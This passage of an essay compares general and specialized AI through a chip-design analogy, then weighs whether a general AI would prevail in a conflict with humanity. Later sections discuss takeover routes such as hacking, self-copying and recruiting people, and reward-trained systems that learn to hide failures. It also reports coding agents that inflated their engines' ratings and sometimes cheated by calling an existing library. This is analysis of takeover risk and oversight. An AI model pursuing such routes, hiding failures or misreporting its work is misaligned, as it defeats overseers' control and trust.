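| Energy per operation | Energy for one addition or multiplication | Energy or money to complete one task | Two chips produce the same sum, but two AI systems can give answers of different quality |
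| Design cost | Engineers, software and masks | Data, computing time and staff for training | The general system costs the most, and a specialist can start from a copy of it |
| Workload | The computations a machine has to do | The requests people make | Training for one task can change how well the system does others, and an AI can set some of its own tasks |
| Retooling time | Two to three years for a custom chip | Often weeks to adapt an existing model | An AI can do some of the retooling |

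The comparison works best for energy. A general chip uses extra energy to fetch and decode instructions, and a general AI model uses extra energy because it is large. Some of its weights store information about law and poetry, and a chip running the model multiplies by many of these weights even when the user only wants a chess move.

### One task can help another

An AI model can get better at one task by learning another, especially when data are scarce, whereas a phone chip doesn't decode video any better because it also has circuits for photographs. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has used Shakespearean sonnets as an example. If a trillion of them existed, training on sonnets alone would probably be the most efficient way to build a system that writes them. Shakespeare wrote only 154, so a developer does better to train on a wide range of English first and then on the sonnets.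 Garfinkel noted that the finished system could still be narrow.

Protein folding is a harder test because it has little to do with language. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 known protein structures into 12,000 questions with checkable answers, such as whether two links of the protein chain touch. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion weights, to answer the questions and predict the proteins' shapes. Its average score on ten sets of questions about other subjects, including graphs, chemistry and spatial puzzles, rose from 45.1 to 48.3 percent, and it improved on all ten.

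Part of such a gain could come from practice with the question format, so the researchers trained other copies on questions in the same format. A copy trained on random arrangements of points gained 0.9 points, and one trained on shuffled answers lost 0.3, so most of the gain seems to come from the real structures. The gain was uneven, though. The copy trained on random points did better than the protein-trained one on two of the science tests, and Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, gained nothing overall.

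Training a model in one domain can also make it worse in others. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a second project involving several of the same researchers, taught the same Qwen model to output protein structures. The model's accuracy on 350 general exam questions fell from 77.4 to 70.3 percent. The first project left the original weights alone and added a small set of new ones, while *Calpha* changed all 9 billion using mostly protein data. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training a model on mathematics problems raised its puzzle score from 9 to 21 percent but lowered its coding score from 67 to 30 percent.

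Adding a circuit to a chip takes area and power from the other circuits but doesn't change what they compute, whereas training a model in one skill can alter all its others. Developers can avoid much of the resulting damage by mixing training data for different skills. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models trained on six subjects at once did about as well in each as models trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better.

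### The specialist is the cheap part

Every custom chip has its own large design cost. In AI, most of the money goes into the general model, and developers can adapt it to each new task for much less. Barnett raised this objection to Drexler's picture of many separate services.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B, another open language model, to fold proteins and answer questions about them. They kept its weights fixed and trained about 700 million extra ones, which took about three weeks on eight GPUs. Adapting the result to one further task, such as predicting what a protein does, took ten days on four GPUs. The two steps took about 5,000 GPU-hours in total, which would cost about $15,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, excluding staff and failed attempts.

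A folding model's TM-score measures how closely its predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. On a standard set of 334 proteins, RumiFold averaged 0.840, and SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model with about as many trained weights, averaged 0.832. SimpleFold scored higher on two other test sets. Lu and colleagues also started with two models that others had already trained, the language model and an encoder for protein sequences. The best specialized models score higher than both RumiFold and SimpleFold. The folding program OpenDDE scored 0.938 on the same 334 proteins when Liu and colleagues gave it related sequences from a database.

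The earlier formula for custom chips shows how much a low cost of specializing matters. A specialist pays for itself if

C(1 − 1/s)(L − d) > N,

where C is the monthly bill on the general system, s the gain, L the job's lifetime, and N and d the cost and delay of creating the specialist. Suppose that a chip costs $30 million and takes 18 months, and that adapting a model costs $100,000, including staff, and takes one month. The table gives the monthly spending above which a specialist with a tenfold gain is worthwhile.

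| How long the job lasts | Custom chip | Adapted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Never | $56,000 |
| 12 months | Never | $10,000 |
| 24 months | $5.6 million | $4,800 |
| 60 months | $790,000 | $1,900 |

On these figures, a job that lasts two years justifies a specialized model at about a thousandth of the spending that would justify a specialized chip. A job that lasts three months can also justify a specialized model. Changing work therefore favours general systems less in AI than in chips, because specialized models can follow the changes more closely.

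The table is based on a specialist that is ten times cheaper to run, which an adapted model often isn't. RumiFold contains all of Qwen3-8B plus its extra weights, and it processes each protein twice before it starts on a question. Its s is no greater than 1 compared with Qwen3-8B, so by the formula it would never be worth building, however small N is. It is still worth building because it can do something that Qwen3-8B can't. To reduce running costs, a developer has to move the skill into a smaller model, which is a separate and often harder job.

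How well a cheap specialist model performs also depends on the model it starts from. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT answered 72.5 percent of questions about wound photographs correctly and Claude 62.1 percent, both ahead of the medical models. Neither version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat Gemma 3, the general model it is built on. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test built around images from experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and four science models 25.0 percent. These specialists resemble Lisp machines, which suited their job but used chip technology a few generations old. General models have been improving so quickly that a specialist built on last year's model can easily do worse than this year's general one.

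General models don't always outperform specialized ones. In *MEDSYN* (2026), a benchmark of complex medical cases, medical models averaged 64.1 percent in cardiology and respiratory medicine. The leading commercial models averaged 60.0 percent, and open general models with ten times as many weights as the medical models averaged 46.2 percent. Studies of doctors' ratings also conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer rated a specialized clinical tool above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose questions to suit doctors who use a clinical support platform, which may have helped the tool, and they acknowledge another study in which general systems came out ahead.

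### Slower or unable

A CPU can do any calculation that a GPU or an ASIC can do, given enough time and memory, but a general AI model without tools may be unable to do a specialized model's task at all.

Liu and colleagues asked four leading chat models to write out the three-dimensional coordinates of 180 proteins without using tools. Versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek averaged between 0.147 and 0.224 on the TM-score. A random walk, which places each link of the chain in an arbitrary direction from the last, averaged 0.138 to 0.149. ESMFold, a specialized program, averaged 0.75 to 0.90 on the same proteins. The chat models nearly always produced a file in the right format, so their low scores came from the shapes they predicted. The experiment used one fixed prompt, and a better one might help a little, but the models scored so close to random that more time alone would probably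 not have closed the gap.

General AI models are much weaker at chess than specialized systems, but they still play with considerable skill. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several systems play 32 games each against chess engines of varying strength and estimated their Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points.

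| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| QUEEN, a 4-billion-weight model specialized for chess | 2697 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |

Dedicated engines are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network. Those ratings come from a list that rates computers against each other, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns against comparing chess ratings from different tournament settings with each other or with ratings from online platforms. Still, Stockfish on a modern PC clearly plays better than any grandmaster, and no language model comes close to it.

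The chess results also show how quickly general models can gain an ability they lacked. *LLM CHESS*, published in December 2025, found that OpenAI's o3 was the only language model tested that played better than the average chess.com member, whose rating was 611. Ten months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating typical of a strong amateur. The two studies use different rating scales, but that can hardly explain the whole rise. A chip never gains abilities this way after it leaves the factory, although better software can make it faster.

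### Calling and writing tools

A language model that can't predict a protein's structure can still run a program that does. The model writes a command containing the protein's sequence, the program calculates the structure, and the model reads the output. A phone's CPU uses the phone's accelerators in much the same way, but the CPU follows a program someone wrote in advance, while the model works out from an ordinary request that it needs the tool.

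The difference between doing a task slowly and being unable to do it matters less once a model can run code, because the model can then use a universal computer. What it can do then depends on whether a suitable program exists, whether the model recognizes that it needs one, and whether it can judge the result.

Researchers disagree about how much information a model loses when it relies on a separate tool. Lu and colleagues argue that a model that calls a folding program loses most of what the program worked out about the protein, because the model has to reason from a short text summary. They therefore built folding into their model, RumiFold. It scored 0.683 out of 1 at predicting what proteins do, compared with 0.638 for a matched model without the folding training. On proteins less similar to any in the training data, RumiFold scored 0.508, about the same as the best earlier system,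 GO-GPT v2, which scored 0.511.

In *Calpha*, a language model with a built-in folding module produced protein structures no more accurate than those from the same kind of module given the protein data directly, and for long proteins they were worse. The language model decides whether a request calls for a structure and, if so, starts the module, which gets all its information about the protein from the language model. The language model started the module on at least 95 percent of folding requests and on at most 1.4 percent of questions that needed only a written answer.

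AI models can also write their own tools, which no chip can do. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build chess engines in 17 programming languages, without giving them chess knowledge or design advice. The median engine took 14 prompts. An engine in a common language cost between $2 and $115 at a standard price for computing, with a median of about $40. The strongest engine was rated about 2096, plus or minus 132 points. In the formula, N is $40 and d is about a day, so a tool like this can pay for itself on a job that needs doing only a few times.

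Garfinkel has suggested that general AI is useful when people don't know which tasks will come up and when new narrow systems are slow or costly to build. He thought Drexler's side might answer that AI would get very good at producing narrow systems on demand, and he wasn't sure who would be right. The chess engines modestly support that answer, but most of the methods for writing one have been public for decades, and nobody could write a good protein-folding program for $40.

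The agents also typically overestimated the strength of their own engines, by 200 to 1,100 points, because they played too few test games and played them too fast. One engine in a low-level language had a claimed rating of 2481 and a measured rating of 1403. The agents used these estimates to decide which changes to keep, and the researchers accepted some unfinished engines because of them. When Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on one overrated engine and had the agent test it against opponents of known strength, the engine gained nearly 400 points for about $30.

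In a few cases the agent cheated by calling an existing chess library instead of writing an engine. This was a failure for the experiment, but a user who only wanted to win at chess would have preferred it, since Stockfish is free and much stronger than anything the agents wrote.

In these sessions a person chose the goal, and the agents decided how to reach it, including which features to add, what to test and when to try something else. A CPU also makes many small decisions as it runs a program, but a programmer wrote the rule for each one. An agent can change its own workload, for example by turning a question it answers badly into one that a program answers well. A specialized AI system has less room to do this because it knows fewer ways to approach a problem.

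### Where chips are still a good guide

The running costs of AI models follow the pattern of chips quite closely. Suppose a general model uses 100 billion weights to produce each token and a small one uses 4 billion, at one byte per weight. The small model needs a twenty-fifth of the arithmetic. It also answers faster, because a GPU that reads 4 trillion bytes a second can generate at most 40 tokens a second for one user with the large model and 1,000 with the small one. For a job that runs millions of times a day, or one where a user is waiting, those differences can matter more than a much wider range of abilities.

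QUEEN shows that a small model can keep a narrow skill. Bhaskar and colleagues say it is about a thousandth the size of frontier models, though this must be an estimate, since developers rarely publish those models' weight counts. They connected a 3-billion-weight language model to the network from Leela Chess Zero and first taught it to answer questions about the position on the board. They then trained it on 15,000 positions with explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation.

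This gave a rating of only 1782. The researchers raised it by training the model on its own analysis. For each position, the model suggested three promising moves and explained the positions they led to. Another language model combined the results into one explanation. Stockfish checked the moves, and the researchers discarded explanations that had got worse and trained the model on the rest. After seven rounds its rating was 2697. A version that started from explanations generated by simple rules, without GPT-5.6 Sol, was about 150 points ahead after three rounds, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not necessary.

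Stockfish could check every move because chess has a fixed goal and an accurate way to measure progress. Protein folding has the same advantage, since laboratories have already measured many structures. Such tasks suit both specialized AI and custom chips because the job doesn't change and the developer can keep improving the system without asking people to judge each answer.

QUEEN did worse on its explanations, which nobody can measure as exactly. Another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol graded each model's explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they used chess ideas such as pins and forks. QUEEN scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61. The judge may have favoured its own style, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than QUEEN, at 3.30, so the weakness is probably real.

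Specialized AI products aren't always cheaper to run, because many add steps to a general model instead of replacing it with a small one. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were slightly more accurate than ordinary language models. In some settings, the agents used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. A specialized chip saves energy because its designer removes what the job doesn't need, and an AI developer has to do the same to get the same saving.

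### One ability or many skills

The comparison with chips is closer if a general model is a collection of separate skills in one set of weights. The model would then resemble a phone chip, which does the work of many separate chips, and a set of specialist models could replace it with little loss except convenience.

Some training experiments support this view. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), further training on either mathematics or code improved models at both, but helped much less on tasks that depend on knowledge. Similarly, in *When Domains Interact* (2026), training in science, logic or puzzles improved a model's mathematics, but its skill at logic and puzzles rose mainly when it trained on those subjects. Even when a model learns six subjects as well together as apart, it may only be storing them separately.

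The protein and chess systems also depend heavily on specialized parts. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave QUEEN's language model a written description of the board instead of the chess network, it lost all its games. In the *Calpha* project, a folding module achieved a TM-score of 0.712 when it worked from a language model trained on proteins with the help of a protein encoder, but only 0.347 when it worked from an ordinary language model that had only the sequence.

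The strongest evidence against the separate-skills view is that learning to fold proteins improved scores on spatial and graph problems. Lu and colleagues also found that RumiFold folded proteins better when it started from weights trained on text than when it started from shuffled or random ones. A small number of its attention heads, the parts of a language model that look for related items in the input, tracked which links of a protein touch, and some of those heads had matched repeated words in the original model. So RumiFold was folding proteins partly with a skill learned from text. But a dedicated model with about as many trained weights folds roughly as well without any text, so it is clearer that this kind of sharing reduces training than that it improves the best performance a model can reach.

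## Whether conflict with humanity would favour general AI

Specialized machines lose their advantage when someone keeps changing their job, and each side in a conflict has a reason to change the other side's job. This suggests an argument about what would happen if AI systems and people ever fought for control:

1. Opponents keep changing the problems that the other side has to solve.
2. General systems beat specialized ones when the problems keep changing.
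3. So a general AI would beat people equipped with specialized AI.

The conclusion might not hold, because people are general too and might have general AI on their side. A single skill might also decide a conflict, rather than the ability to solve many different problems.

### The fourth rotor

In the Second World War, German forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter through a row of turning rotors. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to find each day's settings to read the messages. From 1940 they used the Bombe, a single-purpose electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed and Gordon Welchman improved. They guessed a phrase that a message probably contained and wired it into the Bombe, which ran through the 17,576 possible positions of three rotors (26 × 26 × 26) and stopped wherever the guess could be right.

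On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor. Bletchley Park had already worked out the rotor's wiring, because a U-boat operator had used it by mistake a few weeks earlier, but its 26 possible starting positions gave the Bombes 26 times as many positions to test. The navy's operators chose their three moving rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 336 orders. If a three-rotor run took 15 minutes, one Bombe could test every order in three and a half days, but with the fourth rotor it would have needed three months. The navy had also just changed the code book for its short weather reports, which had been Bletchley's best source of guesses. For more than ten months the codebreakers read almost none of the Atlantic U-boats' messages.

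On 30 October 1942 the destroyer HMS Petard and other ships forced the submarine U-559 to the surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Three British sailors took code books from it, and two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned when it sank. The books included the new weather code. The codebreakers discovered that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine work exactly like the old three-rotor one, apparently so that stations with the old machines could read them. The existing Bombes could break those reports, which left only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to try on the day's other messages. Bletchley Park regained access on 13 December. When the German navy changed its weather code again in March 1943, the codebreakers regained access within about nine days, and Bombes built for four rotors came into use from the middle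 of that year.

A small change therefore defeated a specialized machine, and the replacement took well over a year to arrive. The episode gives less support to general machines, because a programmable computer would also have had to test 26 times as many positions. People provided the flexibility by finding a way to use the old machine on the new problem. The German navy also couldn't change the problem freely, because its own stations had to keep understanding each other, and that requirement left the gap. Monero's developers faced a similar limit when they changed their mining algorithm.

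### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, by playing against a fixed copy of it. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. It played Go poorly in general, and amateurs beat it easily.

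The attacker's most effective method was to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surround KataGo's ring. KataGo seems to misjudge groups that form a closed loop, and it didn't defend the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned to do this himself. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while they examined 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. In one published game, the program's ring was beyond saving by move 189 but wasn't captured until nearly 50 moves later.

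*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences against attackers that beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trick, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Freshly trained attackers got past all three, and one won 91 percent of its games against a defended KataGo that searched little before each move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the attackers to the program's training. An older attacker, adapted to beat the May 2024 version, won 56 percent of its games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. That is far below the original win rate, so the defences helped, but about a year and a half after the first attack, most of the successful attackers were still surrounding rings.

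The rules of Go stayed the same. The opponent only had to steer the game into positions that KataGo's training had barely covered. An opponent can therefore make a specialised system face unfamiliar situations even when the rules of its task are fixed.

The winners were people using a narrow tool, the side that should lose if the argument for general AI is right. Nobody has shown that a general AI would be free of such blind spots. But the attackers needed a copy of their opponent to practise against thousands of times. People in conflict with an AI system might well have such a copy, since the developers would normally hold the system's weights. The copy would be less useful if the system had kept learning somewhere they couldn't reach.

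### Learning unfamiliar games

The claim that general systems do better on changing problems is easier to test in AI than it was a year ago. In March 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of machine reasoning, released a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

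People can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so a model that solves a level by trying everything gets little credit. The table shows how scores rose, using data mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

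| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at the test's release | under 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 72.4% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% |
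| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100% |

The jump in September is partly due to a change in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all models alike and leaves them to write down anything they will need later. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained why this hurt GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries of earlier play, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human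 tester scored 48 percent on the same games.

ARC Prize now also reports results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which gives each model the memory features its developer designed for it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the largest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter, or 96.7 percent with its reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months, so most of the improvement remains when the harness is the same. The scores near 100 percent since then probably come from the Provider Adapter.

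Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on software that rival developers couldn't use. The objection matters less now that models from Google and Anthropic have scored over 97 percent.

The most relevant result for a conflict is how quickly Astra learned. On the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and what each control did. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote new programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. A general system that can write its own specialised programs during a game has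 a retooling time close to zero, while developers often need weeks to adapt a model.

Not every broadly trained model can do this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI test, and they scored 83.9 and 81.7 percent on the second. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4 percent and Inkling scored 2.6 percent. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but the gap suggests that a model can know many subjects and still be slow to learn a new one.

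The games are also easier than a conflict because their rules are fixed and their goals definite. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares their demands, such as coping with novelty and ambiguity, to those of real-world tasks, but ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In a conflict, an opponent can change the rules because the other side has begun to understand them, as the German navy did when it added a rotor to its Enigma machines.

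### People with AI tools as the opponent

Even if general AI adapts best, Barak and Edelman would say that its success in a conflict depends on its opponents. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a single AI will one day far outperform today's people in many fields. But they say that for such a system to take control from humanity, it must also have long-term goals, on the scale of taking over the world, and AIs with long-term goals must be the only powerful ones in several key fields.

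They doubt the second condition. Designing a bridge to a given budget or writing a program that passes its tests is a short-term goal in their sense, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. If AIs that pursue only such goals are nearly as useful as those with long-term goals, people can get most of AI's power from them. An AI with long-term goals would then face people helped by AIs that are excellent engineers, hackers and scientists.

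Their main reason is that the future is chaotic. Complex weather models beat simple ones over the next few days, but far enough ahead no model does better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps most with medium-term plans. As evidence that leadership doesn't depend mainly on processing information, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85. If leadership depended mainly on this kind of intelligence, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

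The same Swedish figures can also support the opposite view, because the heads of larger firms scored higher. Those running firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those running firms with 25 to 249 scored 0.6. We can also infer little about a mind far outside the human range from a test that ranks people within it.

The rest of their case concerns how developers build AI:

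- Developers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term AI without its goals. The chess program Stockfish, for example, adopted ideas from AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding one, so people could use discoveries that they couldn't have made.
- An AI that rewrites its own software may soon reach the limit of what its hardware and data allow, which would slow any runaway self-improvement.
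- Learning from distant rewards is hard. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a system reaches the end of a 100-step task 37 percent of the time but the end of a 1,000-step task only once in about 23,000 attempts. Such a system gets almost no feedback to learn from.
- Developers will therefore train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, and a long-term goal won't reliably emerge unless it helps with those objectives. GPT-3, for instance, learned to predict the next word. It could have made its later predictions easy by writing "blah" over and over, but it didn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

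They conclude that people should invest in defences, such as software with mathematical proofs of security, and in short-term AIs that watch other AIs. Both would also help against human attackers.

### Replies to the chaos argument

A reader of the essay on Barak and Edelman's blog objected that an AI needs only one plan that people don't anticipate, so the burden is on sceptics to show that no such plan exists. Another reader pointed out that scientists and good software engineers also make long-term plans, which makes the distinction between engineers and chief executives less clear.

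Critics on a forum for AI researchers disputed the comparison with weather. A chaotic system's starting point stops mattering when the system keeps returning to the same range of conditions, as the weather does, but wealth and technology have grown for centuries without doing so. If two sides start with equal resources, and one side's grow by 10 percent a year and the other's by 5 percent, the first has about four times as much after thirty years, without either having to predict anything in detail. Barak answered that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such a trend, and that the rest is noise. If that is right, people can follow the rule as well as an AI can, but they would still be behind if the AI started with more resources or could follow the rule faster.

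Another critic thought the chaos argument, even if true, would change only the kind of plan an AI made. An AI without an advantage in long plans would choose short ones, such as breaking into computers, copying itself onto them and recruiting people to help. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better than people at hacking, but they think people would have equally good tools for defence. The outcome would then depend on whether such tools help attackers or defenders more, and hardly at all on the length of anyone's plans.

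The sharpest disagreement was over where long-term goals come from. One critic guessed in 2022 that there was a 40 percent chance of serious trouble from the way developers reward results. A system rewarded for writing software that seems to work may learn to hide its failures. Developers who discover this weeks later will train against it, which may leave them with systems that plan far enough ahead to avoid getting caught. One of the essay's authors replied that companies would suffer much of the harm from such behaviour and so had reason to stop it. He also thought it would have to happen almost every time to make short-term AI useless. The critic agreed that occasional failures would be much less dangerous than consistent ones, but thought people might struggle to tell the honest systems from the others.

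### What longer-running agents have shown

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, AI systems that learned from rewards had succeeded mainly in games and other simple settings. Agents now work for much longer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *Pokémon FireRed*, which takes a person tens of hours, using only images of the screen. It has also won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after its training data ended. The change of harness on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that agents did poorly at long tasks partly because they had poor memory. Software can supply better memory without solving the problem of distant rewards.

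These results count against the view that AI can't pursue a goal over thousands of steps. They are weaker evidence about strategy, because players can see their progress in a game and its rules don't depend on what other people think. Agents still do worse where progress is hard to measure. For example, the coding agents that built chess engines greatly overestimated how strong their engines were. That fits the prediction that AI will be strongest where someone can check the work. No one has run the experiment that would settle the question, in which a company run by AI competes for years with one run by people who have AI advisers.

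The history of chess suggests that human partners may stop being useful as AI improves. In the 1990s and 2000s, people playing with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human player would add nothing. Conflict lacks the fixed rules and perfect information of chess, so people might remain useful in it for much longer.

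### General people and general AI

In the chip comparison, general systems outperform narrow ones when the work changes fast enough. This doesn't imply that AI would outperform people, because people are general too. A person can learn to run a water company, read a captured code book or copy a trick from a Go program. People using specialized AI tools are like the CPU in a phone chip, and the tools are like its accelerators. The record of specialized hardware is evidence against relying on narrow AI with nobody in charge, but nobody proposes to defend humanity that way.

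In this arrangement, as in a phone, the work that the special-purpose parts can't do limits the overall speed. Suppose a team needs ten hours to deal with an attack on a computer network, and narrow tools can do nine of those hours' work a hundred times as fast. The last hour, spent deciding what is going on and what to do about it, still takes an hour, so the response takes about 65 minutes. An AI that did all ten hours' work at the higher speed would need six minutes. By this reasoning, a general AI's advantage over people with tools would come from thinking much faster, since both sides have a general system in charge. The advantage shrinks if the decisions can wait, or if someone can cut off the network while people think.

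People could also remove the delay by letting a general AI of their own make the judgements. The argument from changing tasks then no longer favours either side, and the outcome depends on whose systems are better, how many they have and whether their owners can trust them. Trust is the difficult part, because if the AI on the human side shared the goals of the AI it was supposed to fight, or merely hid its own mistakes, people would have to do the checking themselves and would be slow again. One critic of Barak and Edelman made a milder version of this point, arguing that people often fail to get chatbots to do what they want, whereas an AI with the same abilities built in might not have this problem.

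The history of chips would favour AI over people only if the AI side had an advantage besides breadth, such as faster decisions or control of the general AI that people would otherwise use.

### One overwhelming skill

The argument also assumes that a conflict consists of many kinds of work. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and an enormous advantage in one narrow area. The post illustrates this with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. It multiplies the three scores to get an AI's power, so a serious weakness in any one ability greatly reduces that power. The table gives the power of three imagined AIs that are equally hard to build, and adds two ways of combining a social specialist with a spatial one.

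| AI | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Good at two things | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, badly combined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, combined without loss | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

The formula favours balance, and the specialist wins only because he assumed that one very high score takes no more effort than three modest ones. He also assumed that combining specialists loses most of their skill. Without that loss, the pair would be twenty times as powerful as either alone. Some skills can be combined with almost no loss, as when a chatbot calls Stockfish to choose its chess moves. Others are harder to combine. Manipulating people, for example, may require social skill and knowledge of the subject in the same sentence.

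The product formula may not describe a conflict. If one skill, such as designing a virus or breaking into computers, were enough to win, breadth would hardly matter, and a specialised AI could win with fewer resources. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, added that a person using even a purely narrow tool supplies the general ability it lacks. Barak and Edelman count on this pairing of people and narrow AI for defence, but it is equally available for attack.

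Another commenter replied that a narrow AI can try only one route, which has to work, whereas a general AI can search for the easiest. If five independent routes each had a 20 percent chance of success, an AI that could try all five would succeed at least once about 67 percent of the time. A narrow AI would need a better than 67 percent chance on its one route to be the greater threat. Failed attempts would warn the defenders, so the general AI's advantage would be smaller than this. Defenders who know about one dangerous skill can concentrate on blocking it, as they might for a known virus or kind of intrusion. They can't do this against an opponent that might use any route, unless they have a general system watching all of them.
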